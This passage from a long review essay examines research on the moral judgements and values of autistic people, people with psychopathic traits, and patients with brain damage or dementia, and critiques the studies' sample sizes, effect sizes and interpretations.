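where *t* is the test statistic and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the group sizes. In women the *p*-value was 0.32, which corresponds to a *t* of about 1.0. With 166 autistic and 298 non-autistic women, this gives a *d* of about 0.10, with a 95% margin of error of 0.19 either way. The true gap is therefore unlikely to exceed 0.29. The same steps for 142 autistic and 116 non-autistic men, with a *p*-value of 0.39, give 0.11 plus or minus 0.25, or at most about 0.35. Combining the sexes lowers the limit to about 0.25, even on the unfavourable assumption that both small gaps run in the same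 direction.

A medium-sized difference in care is therefore very unlikely, though a small one is possible, and the two groups' scores probably overlap by at least 90%. This is much better evidence of similarity than most clinical studies provide, but it covers only stated priorities and depends on autistic and non-autistic people understanding the questions in the same way.

Greenberg and colleagues next asked whether the two groups reach similar scores by different processes. Of the participants above, 85 autistic and 173 non-autistic people had also filled in questionnaires on empathy and systemizing. The table shows how empathy and systemizing scores correlate with care and fairness, both for these participants and for a separate general sample of 7,595 volunteers at YourMorals.org.

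| Correlation between | Autistic people (85) | Non-autistic people (173) | General sample, women (3,458) | General sample, men (4,137) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy and care | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Systemizing and care | −0.13 | −0.30 | −0.09 | −0.04 |
| Empathy and fairness | −0.03 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Systemizing and fairness | 0.24 | −0.04 | −0.02 | 0.02 |

Systemizing is associated with fairness only in the autistic group. Greenberg and colleagues infer that autistic people may rely more on systemizing when they judge fairness, and so reach similar judgements in a different way. If this is right, it is an unusually direct example of different reasoning leading to shared values.

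But one correlation being significant and the other not does not mean that the two differ. Greenberg and colleagues do not test the difference directly. The standard method, Fisher's *z*, first stretches each correlation so that its sampling error no longer depends on its size, which turns 0.24 into 0.245 and leaves −0.04 almost unchanged. The difference is then divided by its standard error:

*z* = (0.245 + 0.040) / √(1/82 + 1/170) ≈ 2.1

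The numbers 82 and 170 are the group sizes minus three. A *z* of 2.1 corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.03, so the correlations probably differ, but the evidence is marginal. The results table also allows eight such comparisons (four measures of empathy and systemizing, each with care and fairness). If they were independent and none of the true correlations differed, at least one would still have a *p*-value below 0.05 about a third of the time. Using the general sample as the comparison group barely reduces the uncertainty, because most of it comes from the group of 85 autistic people. Even taken at face value, the correlation means that systemizing accounts for only about 6% of the variation in autistic people's fairness scores.

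The evidence is weaker for a related claim by Greenberg and colleagues, that care is correlated with affective empathy in autistic people but with both affective and cognitive empathy in others. The correlation between cognitive empathy and care is 0.12 in the autistic group and 0.21 in the comparison group. The same method gives a *z* of only about 0.7 for this difference, which is not good evidence that the groups differ.

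The general sample is large enough to avoid most of these problems. In it, systemizing had almost no correlation with fairness, contrary to what Greenberg and colleagues predicted, and very little with care. Empathy had a correlation of nearly 0.3 with care. A subset of 1,271 people also completed a questionnaire that separates perspective-taking from empathic concern. Empathic concern was by far the best predictor of care and the only significant positive predictor of fairness. Loyalty and authority were essentially unrelated to either empathy or systemizing.

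This seems to support the view that values depend on motivational rather than cognitive differences, but part of the correlation between empathic concern and care probably comes from overlap between the questionnaires. On empathic concern items, people rate whether they have tender feelings for the less fortunate, and on care items, whether suffering matters to their moral judgements. These questions are so similar that someone who agrees with the first will tend to agree with the second. The near-zero correlations with systemizing are harder to dismiss, because a sample of thousands would have revealed even a modest relationship.

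Systemizing is sometimes linked to politics too. Among people whose systemizing most exceeded their empathizing, 17% of men and 10% of women called themselves libertarians, compared with 7% of the whole sample. But Greenberg and colleagues found that among 805 people who had answered questions about liberty, support for economic liberty was associated with low empathy, not with high systemizing. Most people in every group were liberals, as were 75% of the whole sample.

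Children show a similar pattern. In *Moral Foundations Theory Among Autistic and Neurotypical Children*, Dempsey, Moore and colleagues (2022) played 24 short stories to 25 autistic and 23 non-autistic children aged 8 to 12. In one story a child punches another in the stomach, and in a different one a child teaches outsiders a club's secret password. The two groups rated the acts about equally bad on all five foundations. Autistic children were somewhat more inclined to recommend punishment for harmless oddities, such as eating soup with a fork, but this was only a trend. Groups this small would reliably reveal only a large difference, so the five matching results are weaker evidence of similarity than they might seem.

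### Accidental harm

The clearest reported difference between autistic and non-autistic people's moral judgements concerns accidents. Moran and colleagues ran a small study using stories like the one about Grace and the white powder. The groups reliably differed on only one of the four story types, accidental harm, which the autistic adults judged more harshly. The difference was large (*d* of roughly 1.1), but because the groups were so small, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.9.

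The autistic participants could tell what other people believed. In a separate test, they read stories for ten seconds each and answered questions about characters' false beliefs. Their speed and accuracy did not differ reliably from those of a comparison group. They also could not have forgotten what Grace, a character in one of the moral stories, thought was in the container, because each moral story stayed on the screen while they rated it.

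Moran and colleagues therefore attribute the difficulty to using beliefs. To excuse Grace, a reader has to recognise that she thought the powder was sugar, infer that she meant only to sweeten the coffee, and give this enough weight to override the fact that someone died. The death is vivid and comes at the end, while her innocent belief can't be seen. On this account, a reader with a weak grasp of Grace's intention judges her mainly by the outcome. Rosenthal and colleagues' finding that autistic adults have trouble inferring intentions from beliefs would fit a difficulty at the second step.

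The right temporoparietal junction, a region behind the ear, is active when people think about others' thoughts. In brain studies, non-autistic people with more activity there blame others less for accidents. When researchers disrupt the region with magnetic pulses, people rely less on what a character believed when they judge the character's actions.

Evidence from a different population also supports it. *Increased moral condemnation of accidental harm in institutionalized adolescents* (Baez, Herrera and colleagues, 2018) compared 35 boys who had lived in institutional care with 22 boys raised by their biological families. The boys from institutions judged accidental harm more harshly, by about the same margin as the autistic adults in Moran and colleagues' study, and again the groups agreed on the other three kinds of story. The boys from institutions also scored lower on a test of reading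 mental states from photographs of eyes, and across both groups, boys with lower scores judged accidents more harshly. In a second task, the two groups reported similar concern for victims and similar discomfort at seeing them hurt.

These boys were not selected for autism, so the shared pattern suggests that weak theory of mind is responsible, whatever its cause. This isn't conclusive, because the boys from institutions also had weaker executive functions (the abilities that control attention and impulses). After Baez and colleagues adjusted for executive functions, these boys were no longer more likely to mistake accidents for deliberate acts, but the difference in how much punishment they recommended remained. Growing up in an institution may also teach children values that give excuses little weight.

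Other studies of autistic people are mixed. *Mental State Understanding and Moral Judgment in Children with Autistic Spectrum Disorder* (Margoni and Surian, 2016) reviews evidence that autistic people rely more on outcomes in moral judgment than others do. In a 2013 study by Buon and colleagues, autistic adults rated accidents as both more punishable and more intentional than other adults did. The second rating matters because someone who thinks an accident was partly intentional has misread the person who caused it rather than applied a different moral standard. In one study of children aged 4 to 14, the autistic children did not distinguish deliberate from accidental bad acts, such as missing a meeting by choice or because the bus broke down. In another study, autistic schoolchildren did judge deliberate harm more harshly than accidental harm, although they didn't mention intentions when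 explaining why.

Dempsey and colleagues cite a study in which autistic and non-autistic young people assigned blame in the same way, and another in which both groups gave more weight to intent as they got older. They conclude that research has not shown a robust link between theory of mind and moral judgement in autistic people. Reviews disagree about both the findings and how to interpret them, and the studies differ in participants' ages, tasks and sample sizes, which makes it hard to tell which results are the exceptions.

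Language may explain some of the difficulty that autistic children have with such stories. For *Narrative discourse comprehension in Greek-speaking children with autism spectrum disorder* (2026), Peristeri, Kosma and colleagues read two of Aesop's fables to 25 autistic children whose average age was almost nine. The children did worse than others their age at saying what the characters thought and felt, but no worse than younger children with similar language skills. How well they could state the moral depended on how complex the fable's language was. Language is a less likely explanation for Moran and colleagues' results, since their autistic participants had an average IQ of 120.

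People who judge Grace harshly could still be doing so either because they have trouble taking her innocent belief into account or because they hold a stricter view of carelessness. Prompting them to consider her intentions should soften their judgment in the first case but not in the second. Buon and colleagues' finding favors the first explanation, but asking participants for their reasons would test this more directly. Societies differ in how much they excuse accidents, so weighing outcomes heavily isn't a sign of a disorder.

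Under both interpretations, autistic and non-autistic people still agree on a good deal. Autistic participants condemn deliberate harm as strongly as others do. Margoni and Surian also report that autistic people can distinguish moral violations, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as wearing pajamas to school. Autistic people may do this partly by attending to visible signs of harm. In one study, autistic children judged a wrong act more harshly if the victim cried, while other children did not.

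### Sacrificial dilemmas and alexithymia

*Selective impairment of cognitive empathy for moral judgment in adults* (2013) reported that autistic adults chose the utilitarian option, such as pushing the man off the footbridge, more often than others did. This might be expected if autistic people cared less about victims. The autistic adults who chose the utilitarian option were also worse at inferring people's thoughts and intentions. But the study used only one dilemma of each type, so its result may depend on the particular stories.

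*Divergent roles of autistic and alexithymic traits in utilitarian moral judgments* (Patil, Melsbach and colleagues, 2016) analysed how 15 autistic and 16 non-autistic adults answered "Would you do it?" for six dilemmas that involved direct physical force, six that didn't, and six practical problems with no moral content. The groups did not differ significantly. If anything, the autistic participants were less willing to use force to sacrifice someone, by about 12 percentage points (*d* = 0.57). That is not a small gap, but the data are compatible with anything from no real difference to one of 27 points.

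Patil and colleagues think that group averages hide two opposing tendencies. Alexithymia is difficulty in identifying and describing one's own emotions. About 10% of the general population have it to a clinically significant degree, compared with 40–65% of autistic people. In Patil and colleagues' study, 7 of the 15 autistic participants had it at that level, and none of the others did. Several studies suggest that the emotional difficulties often attributed to autism come from alexithymia. For example, autistic people show typical brain responses to other people's pain once researchers account for alexithymia.

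Patil and colleagues fitted a statistical model that estimates the separate effects of autistic traits and alexithymia, holding the other constant in each case. Participants with more alexithymia reported less concern for others, and those with less concern were more willing to sacrifice the victim. Participants with more autistic traits reported more personal distress in tense situations, and those with more distress were less willing to sacrifice the victim. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so a study with a different proportion of alexithymic participants could find a difference in either direction, which would explain why earlier results conflict.

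This account is plausible, but 15 people are far too few to establish it. The model explained almost 70% of the variation in willingness, which is easy with several predictors and few cases. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that estimates from such a small sample are unstable. They repeated the main analysis with a simpler model and got the same pattern, but from the same 15 people. The link between alexithymia and concern for others was also only marginally significant.

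If the account is right, both traits that change people's answers do so through feelings, one through concern for the victim and the other through a wish to escape a distressing situation. A score for perspective-taking, which is closer to theory of mind, made the model fit worse. Patil and colleagues did find one possible role for reasoning. Autistic participants with higher non-verbal ability tended to refuse the sacrifice more often, while those with higher ability in the comparison group tended to refuse it less often. Patil and colleagues suggest that able autistic people learn the rule against harming others and stick to it to cope with confusing social situations, but the correlation in the autistic group was weak enough to be due to chance.

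If nearly half of the autistic participants in a study also have alexithymia, or difficulty identifying and describing their own emotions, a difference between them and neurotypical participants may have a motivational cause as well as a cognitive one. If the two influences pull in opposite directions, both may have an effect even when the groups don't differ. Greenberg and colleagues did not measure alexithymia, but their autistic participants reported lower cognitive empathy than others and similar affective empathy, so their comparison comes closer to isolating theory of mind. Researchers often describe psychopathy as the reverse profile, with reduced affective empathy and intact cognitive empathy.

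### From judgement to behavior

There is much less research on autistic people's moral behavior than on their moral judgements. Some of it uses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split ten coins and the other either accepts the offer or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Many people reject an offer of one to three coins to punish the proposer. According to Rozenkrantz and colleagues, a series of studies found that autistic people were twice as likely as non-autistic people to accept such offers.

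Rozenkrantz and colleagues count this as enhanced rationality, since a few coins are better than none. One could equally call it a weaker commitment to fairness, though the autistic women in Greenberg and colleagues' study had higher fairness scores. But a person may think a low offer is wrong and still accept it because they see no point in making both players poorer to punish it. Or they may not see the offer as an insult, in which case the difference is again one of theory of mind. We can't tell from the choice alone which explanation is right.

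Dempsey and colleagues describe a study of children aged 6 to 12 in which non-autistic children cooperated less with partners they had seen behave badly, while autistic children cooperated just as much as before. Yet other research found autistic children of the same age more likely to say that a child who hits another should be punished. So an autistic child may condemn an act without turning against the person who did it. Dempsey and colleagues worry that this makes autistic children less popular with their peers and possibly more exposed to bullying. It could also be seen as forgiveness, or at least a reluctance to hold grudges.

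In both cases, the difference is in how people respond to wrongdoers, and neither suggests that autistic people treat others worse. Greenberg and colleagues also mention brain-imaging work in which autistic and non-autistic people made the same moral decisions about written dilemmas but showed different brain activity. This would be expected if different processes can support the same choice, although differences in brain activity have many possible causes, including the effort of reading.

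### Schizophrenia, ADHD and aphantasia

Schizophrenia affects both theory of mind and emotion, so it is a less selective test than autism. In *Moral decision-making is altered in patients with schizophrenia*, Ahmadzadeh, Sarabi-Jamab and colleagues (2025) asked 32 patients and 32 controls in Iran to rate everyday acts, such as giving money to a homeless woman or inventing an excuse to leave one's grandmother. The groups rated good acts similarly, but patients rated bad acts at 3.0 out of 7 for moral appropriateness, compared with 2.2 for controls.

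The difference is about one standard deviation, but both groups disapproved on average. The patients also thought the bad acts did more good for other people. If they believed the grandmother was better off with a polite lie, their milder verdict would follow from a different view of the facts. Ahmadzadeh and colleagues did not test whether the perceived benefits explained the milder verdicts. They found no reliable difference in how harmful or emotionally intense the acts seemed.

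The German vignette study of schizophrenia found that patients could still understand intentions when making moral judgements. So a condition that often involves poor theory of mind doesn't always produce the pattern Moran and colleagues saw in autism.

ADHD, which affects attention and impulse control, appears in these studies mostly as a complication. In Dempsey and colleagues' sample, 32% of the autistic children also had ADHD, and none of the other children did. Any difference between the groups could therefore have come from autism or ADHD.

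Aphantasia, the absence of mental imagery, would in principle be a cleaner test than any of these conditions. Ruth returned the wallet because she pictured its owner in a panic. Someone who cannot picture the owner would have to reach the same decision another way, and if they did so as reliably as Ruth does, imagery would be only one way of caring about a stranger.

### Deficits, strengths and volunteers

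Much of this research describes autistic people's judgements as failures. Moran and colleagues write of "impaired" theory of mind and of participants who do not excuse accidents as they should, although the task has no correct answers. Dempsey and colleagues object that researchers often treat subtle differences as deficits, and point out that non-autistic people also misread autistic people's intentions. They designed their own study with autistic community members, and chose moral foundations theory partly because it describes differences between people without ranking them.

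Describing differences as strengths can also distort the evidence. When an autistic person accepts an offer of two coins out of ten, calling this "enhanced rationality" assumes that maximizing one's own money is the right goal. Taylor and colleagues warn that unsupported claims of this kind create expectations that many autistic people can't meet. It is safest to report what people chose, and to call a choice an error only when the question has a right answer, as the bat-and-ball problem does.

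The samples are a more serious limitation. Greenberg and colleagues recruited volunteers online who reported their own diagnoses. Bastan and colleagues' autistic participants were mostly highly educated, and many came from a university research database. People who choose to fill in a long questionnaire about morality may care about morality more than average, whether or not they are autistic, which could make the two groups look more alike than they are.

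These studies also leave out most autistic people with intellectual disabilities or little speech, because participants must read stories and rate them on numerical scales. If people's values do differ when their minds differ enough, the data may be missing the people who would show it. To include many of them, researchers would have to observe how they treat others instead of asking what they think.

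## Psychopathy and brain damage

Psychopathy is supposed to be the reverse of autism, with reasoning largely intact and concern for others reduced. If values depend more on concern than on reasoning, psychopathic people should have noticeably different values from other people.

The main clinical instrument for measuring psychopathy is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised. A trained rater interviews someone, reads their records and scores 20 items from 0 to 2. A total of 30 or more usually counts as psychopathy. The items fall into four facets: interpersonal (such as lying and manipulation), affective (such as lack of remorse), lifestyle (such as impulsiveness) and antisocial (such as juvenile crime). *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that 1% to 4.5% of adults and 10% to 35% of prisoners or offenders are psychopathic.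 But psychopathic traits vary by degree across the whole population, and many studies measure them with questionnaires in students or online volunteers.

Low empathy and a criminal record both raise a person's score on the psychopathy checklist, so people with high scores are expected to lack empathy and commit crimes. What they think is right and wrong is still an open question.

### Whether reasoning is intact

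*Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, personality disorders, & conduct problems* (Sanchez de Ribera, Kavish and Boutwell, 2018) combined 105 correlations from 27,094 people and found that psychopathy goes with very slightly lower intelligence (*r* = −0.07). Intelligence therefore accounts for about 0.5% of the variation in psychopathy. By contrast, Hervey Cleckley, the psychiatrist whose 1941 book shaped the modern diagnosis, listed "good intelligence" among the features of psychopathy, and films have since portrayed psychopaths as evil geniuses.

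Theory of mind is also slightly weaker in psychopathy. Song and colleagues combined 42 studies of 7,463 people, using only tasks with right and wrong answers, and found a correlation of −0.13, or 1.6% of the variance. The correlation was about the same for tasks about beliefs as for tasks about emotions. The typical study had only a 22% chance of detecting a relationship this weak, which helps explain why earlier reviewers disagreed about whether it exists.

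Psychopathic people may also take others' perspectives less often than most people do. *Rational, emotional, or both?* (Hauser, Neumann and colleagues, 2021) describes research in which psychopathic people did as well as others when told to take someone's perspective, but worse when they weren't told to. The difference could be cognitive, since most people track others' thoughts automatically. It could also be motivational, since someone who doesn't care what others think has less reason to track it.

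A 1997 experiment suggests that people with psychopathy have less concern for others. As Sackris describes in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, Robert Blair's team measured sweating in 18 psychopathic offenders as they looked at pictures. The offenders reacted less than other men to crying faces, but just as much to threatening pictures such as a shark's mouth. So the premise is roughly right, although the group was small and reasoning in psychopathy is not completely typical.

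### Moral judgements and stated priorities

Marshall and colleagues combined 23 studies with a total of 4,376 people. The studies related psychopathy either to decisions in sacrificial dilemmas or to moral reasoning, measured by tests such as the Defining Issues Test. A separate analysis covered moral foundations in 4,294 people. The table adds the share of variance each correlation explains.

| Psychopathic traits and | Correlation | Variance explained |
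|---|---|---|
| Accepting the sacrifice in dilemmas | 0.16 | 2.6% |
| Less mature moral reasoning | 0.10 | 1.0% |
| Care | −0.26 | 6.8% |
| Fairness | −0.17 | 2.9% |
| Sanctity | −0.15 | 2.3% |
| Authority | −0.14 | 2.0% |
| Loyalty | −0.07 | 0.5% |

For two groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.16 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.32, so their answers would overlap by 87%. The correlations for moral reasoning (*p* = 0.11) and loyalty were too weak to distinguish from zero. These figures may be too high, because the average correlation across dilemmas and reasoning was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, though this difference was not quite statistically significant.

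One possible reason such relationships are weak is that student samples contain few people with extreme traits (range restriction). Marshall and colleagues found no reliable difference between offenders and other samples, but there were too few studies of offenders to settle the matter.

Care has the strongest relationship with psychopathy, as one would expect if psychopathic people lack concern for others. But as with empathic concern, some of the relationship is probably due to overlap between questionnaires, because psychopathy scales measure callousness.

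### Knowing and caring

Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) compared psychopathic offenders with other offenders and with healthy people, and found that all three groups answered sacrificial dilemmas similarly. They concluded that psychopathic people know right from wrong but don't care. Marshall and colleagues list the study's correlation between psychopathy and sacrificial answers as 0.02, in a sample of 32 offenders. With so few people, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.33 to 0.37. The dilemmas also tested only whether psychopathic people know right from wrong, and the claim that they don't care is inferred from their diagnosis and history.

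In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Sébastien Tassy's team tested both moral judgment and moral choice in the same people. They asked 102 French students, 91 of them women, "Is it acceptable?" and "Would you?" about each of ten dilemmas. In one, deadly fumes are about to reach 53 hospital patients, and the participant can divert them to a room where a single patient is sleeping. For every ten extra points on interpersonal and affective psychopathic traits, the odds of choosing the sacrifice were about 1.5 times higher, but the odds of judging it acceptable were only 1.1 times higher, which could be chance.

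This looks like knowledge without motivation, but Tassy's team did not test whether the two effects differ. Based on the published *p*-values, the difference would be statistically significant only if the correlation between the two estimates were above about 0.6. It may well be that high, since the same students answered both questions, but the paper does not report it.

In half of the dilemmas, the potential victim was a relative, such as a cousin. Kinship cut the odds of choosing the sacrifice by about two-thirds but hardly changed how acceptable the students judged it. So people in general, not only psychopathic people, would act on considerations that they leave out of their judgements. Students with more psychopathic traits favoured their relatives about as much as other students did.

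Hauser and colleagues asked 60 male offenders in Germany both "Is it acceptable?" and "Would you?" Half of the men scored at least 25 on the checklist. In the standard dilemmas, the total score was not reliably related to either judgements or choices. Answers to the two questions had a correlation of 0.89, which suggests that the second measures much the same thing as the first and reveals little about what a person would really do. Men who scored higher on the affective facet, which includes lack of empathy, were less willing to sacrifice the victim in some conditions, the opposite of what one would expect. However, separating the effects of four related facets in 60 people gives unstable results, and offenders in institutions have reason to make a good impression.

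### Causing fear

Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, suggest that moral dilemmas don't reveal how psychopathic people's judgments differ because the dilemmas concern physical harm. Everyone knows the rule against injuring people, so a psychopathic person can repeat it without caring about the victim. The rule against frightening people is less explicit, so judging whether it is wrong to frighten someone may depend more on finding that person's fear bad.

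In the first study, 40 adults rated how acceptable it would be to say things such as "You better watch your back." Those with more psychopathic traits found frightening statements more acceptable (*r* = 0.35), while their care scores were only slightly lower (*r* = −0.13, which could be chance). The second study, with 39 people, held the action constant. In every version, a stranger in a park laughs at you and you throw a rock at him. The rock either knocks him out or misses, and he either sees it coming or never notices.

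Participants with below-average psychopathy scores judged it worse to frighten the stranger than to miss him without his noticing. Those with above-average scores did not reliably judge either one worse, though they condemned injuring him about as strongly as the others did. A third study, of 51 people, found a similar result.

Both groups agreed about how frightened the stranger would be. This points to a difference in values, because the high scorers recognised the fear but gave it less weight. But the stories made the fear obvious, as Cardinale and Marsh acknowledge, so the study could have missed a difference in people's ability to notice it.

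The comparison also depends on dividing the participants at the median score. When Cardinale and Marsh used the full range of scores, psychopathy changed how harm and fear combined in people's judgements, but it had no reliable linear relationship with judgements of fear alone. They argue that high scorers may reason in a qualitatively different way, but splitting a small sample in half can also produce a difference by chance, and the group difference in the third study narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.052).

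### What the CNI model changes

People can accept a sacrifice for different reasons, so the CNI model separately estimates sensitivity to consequences (*C*), sensitivity to moral norms (*N*) and a general preference for inaction (*I*). *Beyond Trolleyology*, by Bertram Gawronski and Nyx Ng, reviews 67 studies that use the model.

Each dilemma has four versions. In one dilemma, you run a hospital where a student has a contagious virus. She also has an immune deficiency, so the drug that would stop the virus from spreading would kill her.

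| | Acting does more good than harm | Acting does more harm than good |
|---|---|---|
| **A norm forbids acting** | Give her the drug to stop a virus that kills children and old people | Give her the drug to stop a virus that causes stomach cramps |
| **A norm requires acting** | Send her home for life-saving treatment, at the risk of spreading stomach cramps | Send her home for life-saving treatment, at the risk of spreading a deadly virus |

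The model assumes that a person's answer follows the consequences with probability *C*. If it doesn't, it follows the norm with probability *N*. If it follows neither, the person chooses inaction with probability *I* and action otherwise. The probability of acting is then:

- forbidden, more good than harm: *C* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*)
- forbidden, more harm than good: (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*)
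- required, more good than harm: *C* + (1 − *C*)*N* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*)
- required, more harm than good: (1 − *C*)*N* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*)

Researchers choose the values of *C*, *N* and *I* that best fit the answers. Suppose Helen, who counts everyone's welfare, has *C* = 0.4, *N* = 0.4 and *I* = 0.5, while Piet, who counts only his own, has *C* = 0.1, *N* = 0.1 and *I* = 0.4. To stop the deadly virus, Helen gives the student the lethal drug 58% of the time and Piet 59%. An ordinary trolley dilemma contains only this version, so Helen and Piet would look almost the same on it. But to prevent stomach cramps, Helen kills the student 18% of the time and Piet 49%.

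Across studies, psychopathic traits have a correlation of −0.45 with sensitivity to norms, −0.15 with sensitivity to consequences and −0.16 with the preference for inaction. The first correlation explains about 21% of the variance, eight times as much as the correlation of 0.16 that Marshall and colleagues found for dilemmas. A person who cares less about norms will accept more sacrifices, while one who cares less about consequences will accept fewer, so the two effects partly cancel in a single score. People with more psychopathic traits give slightly less weight to the greater good, which contradicts the idea that they are more utilitarian.

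Gawronski and Ng stress that these figures describe patterns in people's answers, not the thoughts behind them. Carelessness could produce some of the same patterns. A participant who answers at random will show almost no sensitivity to consequences or norms and will score near the middle of a psychopathy questionnaire, which is higher than most people score. In Tassy's sample, for example, the average was 49 on a scale with a midpoint of 65. Unless researchers screen out careless participants, they will overestimate the relationship between psychopathy and low sensitivity to consequences or norms.

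The experiment that asked some participants for their own view and others for society's view used this model. People with more psychopathic traits differed in their sensitivity to norms in both conditions, which suggests that they partly misjudge what society condemns and partly reject it. Another study linked their low sensitivity to norms more to the interpersonal and affective facets of psychopathy than to impulsiveness and delinquency. This suggests that how people feel about others explains the low sensitivity better than poor self-control does.

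### The sceptics' case

For most of its history, psychopathy has meant something like moral blindness. Cleckley compared one patient to a colour-blind man who can repeat the words for colours without knowing what they refer to. Sackris argues that experiments have never confirmed that psychopaths are morally blind.

The best-known evidence in its favor is a 1995 experiment by Blair on the difference between moral rules and conventions. Most people, including young children, say it would be fine to speak in class without raising a hand if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting another child would still be wrong. Blair reported that psychopathic offenders were less likely to make this distinction. But he tested only ten, and the conclusion rests on six who failed to make it. They also erred in an unexpected direction, by treating conventions as moral rules. Sackris suggests that men in a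 secure hospital may have wanted to seem especially moral, and reports that every later attempt to replicate the result has failed.

Sackris also cites a 2020 review in which Larsen, Jalava and Griffiths concluded that clinically diagnosed psychopaths seem as capable of moral judgement as other people. Brain scans have not settled the question. Two analyses that drew on many of the same studies gave conflicting results on whether the amygdala, a region involved in fear and other emotions, is less active in psychopathy.

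Small studies that find no deficit don't rule one out, but they are evidence against moral blindness, which should be easy to detect. The sceptics have a weaker case against the claim that psychopathic people make ordinary moral judgements but have little motivation to follow them. Sackris replies that if their emotions were dulled, they would also have trouble choosing food or clothes. That would be true if all their emotions were weak, but someone can enjoy food and fear sharks while being unmoved by a crying face, as the men in Blair's 1997 experiment appeared to be.

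Sackris argues more generally that the brain has no separate faculty for moral judgement, so no such faculty can be damaged on its own. Even if this is right, a person could lose one of the motives that feed into moral judgement. Sympathy, for example, also affects how people choose gifts and tell jokes, and it can be weak whether or not the brain has a separate moral faculty.

### Damage to the adult brain

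Psychopathy develops over a lifetime, so its causes are hard to separate from its effects, but brain damage can change someone whose values were ordinary before. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, at the bottom of the frontal lobes near the midline, helps bring emotion into decisions. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, tested six adults with damage to this region on both sides of the brain. The patients endorsed sacrifices such as pushing the man off the footbridge more often than comparison groups did, but their answers to other kinds of moral dilemma were normal.

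*Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* reviews later studies that found the same pattern. The patients decide faster than other people in dilemmas where they would have to cause serious injury themselves, and they sweat less while deciding. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* reports that healthy people who sweat more in response to such dilemmas are less willing to do the harm. These findings suggest that a feeling of horror normally holds people back.

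But weak emotion can't explain everything about these patients. In the ultimatum game, they are more likely than others to reject an unfair offer, giving up real money in what looks like anger. *The role of social cognition in decision making* concludes that a simple account based on reduced emotion won't work, and adds that nobody knows what the patients would do on a real footbridge. The patients also tend to judge attempted and accidental harm by the outcome and neglect the person's intentions. This difference is partly cognitive and resembles a pattern some studies have found in autism.

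Damage to the hippocampus, which supports memory, has the opposite effect on judgements about moral dilemmas. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found that patients with this damage approved of sacrifices less often than other people and showed stronger emotional arousal (*Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*). A condition known mainly for its cognitive effects can therefore change moral judgements, though here too the change may happen through emotion.

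### Damage early in life

People who suffer ventromedial damage in adulthood have already had decades to learn moral rules. *Arrested development* (Taber-Thomas et al., 2014) compared them with a small group whose damage dated from childhood. The childhood-onset group was more likely to endorse breaking a moral rule or hurting someone for their own benefit, while the adult-onset group rejected such acts as often as healthy people did. *The neurobiology of moral sense* describes a similar difference in behavior, in which damage before age 16 can lead to severe antisocial conduct that persists despite repeated attempts to correct it.

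This suggests that people need certain emotional responses to acquire a concern for others, but can keep much of what they have learned if those responses later weaken. If so, the adult patients' ordinary judgements are a poor guide to what someone who never had the responses would value. Other explanations are possible, though. A childhood brain injury can disrupt schooling, friendships and family life, any of which could also affect moral development.

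### Frontotemporal dementia

The behavioral variant of frontotemporal dementia destroys parts of the frontal and temporal lobes, and it changes people's personality and social conduct before it seriously affects their memory. Capitani, Lozzi and colleagues review 17 studies in *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases* (2026), 12 of which include patients with this variant. They conclude that the disease consistently makes people more utilitarian by blunting their emotions.

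The individual studies are less consistent than this. In one study, ten patients were more willing than others to do harm up close, and showed less physical arousal as they decided. In another, 26 patients made ordinary moral decisions and differed only in how they felt afterwards. About 62% felt "extremely good" after choosing in a difficult dilemma. A third study found that patients who would push the man were worse at reading emotions from people's eyes than patients who wouldn't, but no lower in empathy or moral knowledge. The disease also impairs planning and self-control, so patients' choices may not reflect a loss of concern alone.

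Alzheimer's disease is a useful comparison because it damages memory and reasoning first. Capitani and colleagues report that Alzheimer's patients usually remain averse to harming people, although 25 patients in one study did worse than healthy people on an interview that tests moral reasoning. Alzheimer's patients seem to have more trouble justifying their values than keeping them. A study that directly compared 26 Alzheimer's patients with 26 frontotemporal dementia patients found that both groups still knew the moral norms, but only the frontotemporal dementia group had trouble with quick, emotional judgements.

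Capitani and colleagues left out studies of cheating and dishonesty, so their review contains little evidence about how patients behave. This gap is serious because families often notice changes in conduct that would not appear in patients' answers to moral dilemmas.

### What a few patients can show

Lesion studies often include very few people. With seven patients and seven controls, as in one of the dementia studies, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if *d* is about 1.6, which means the two groups' distributions overlap by only 42%. Even if all six patients in a study behaved the same way, the proportion of similar patients who would do so could be as low as 61%, since 0.61⁶ is about 0.05. The patients researchers find may also be unusual, because odd behavior often brings people to a specialist.

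Capitani and colleagues describe Mr. U, a 58-year-old man with early frontotemporal dementia. He had lost much of his empathy and his ability to recognise emotions, yet he reasoned about moral dilemmas in an impartial, altruistic way. If the tests were accurate, reduced empathy doesn't always make people reason selfishly. One case can't show how often this happens. It also can't show whether someone who had never had normal empathy could reason as Mr. U did, because his brain had been healthy for most of his life.

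### Whether moral concern needs empathy

David Hume held that morality grows out of sympathy, and psychopathy seems to support him. The philosopher Jeanette Kennett argues in *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002) that autism is a counterexample, because autistic people also have trouble with empathy, yet many are deeply conscientious. Following Kant, Kennett concludes that psychopathic people instead lack a concern to act on good reasons. They often neglect reasons to look after their own future as well as reasons to help others.

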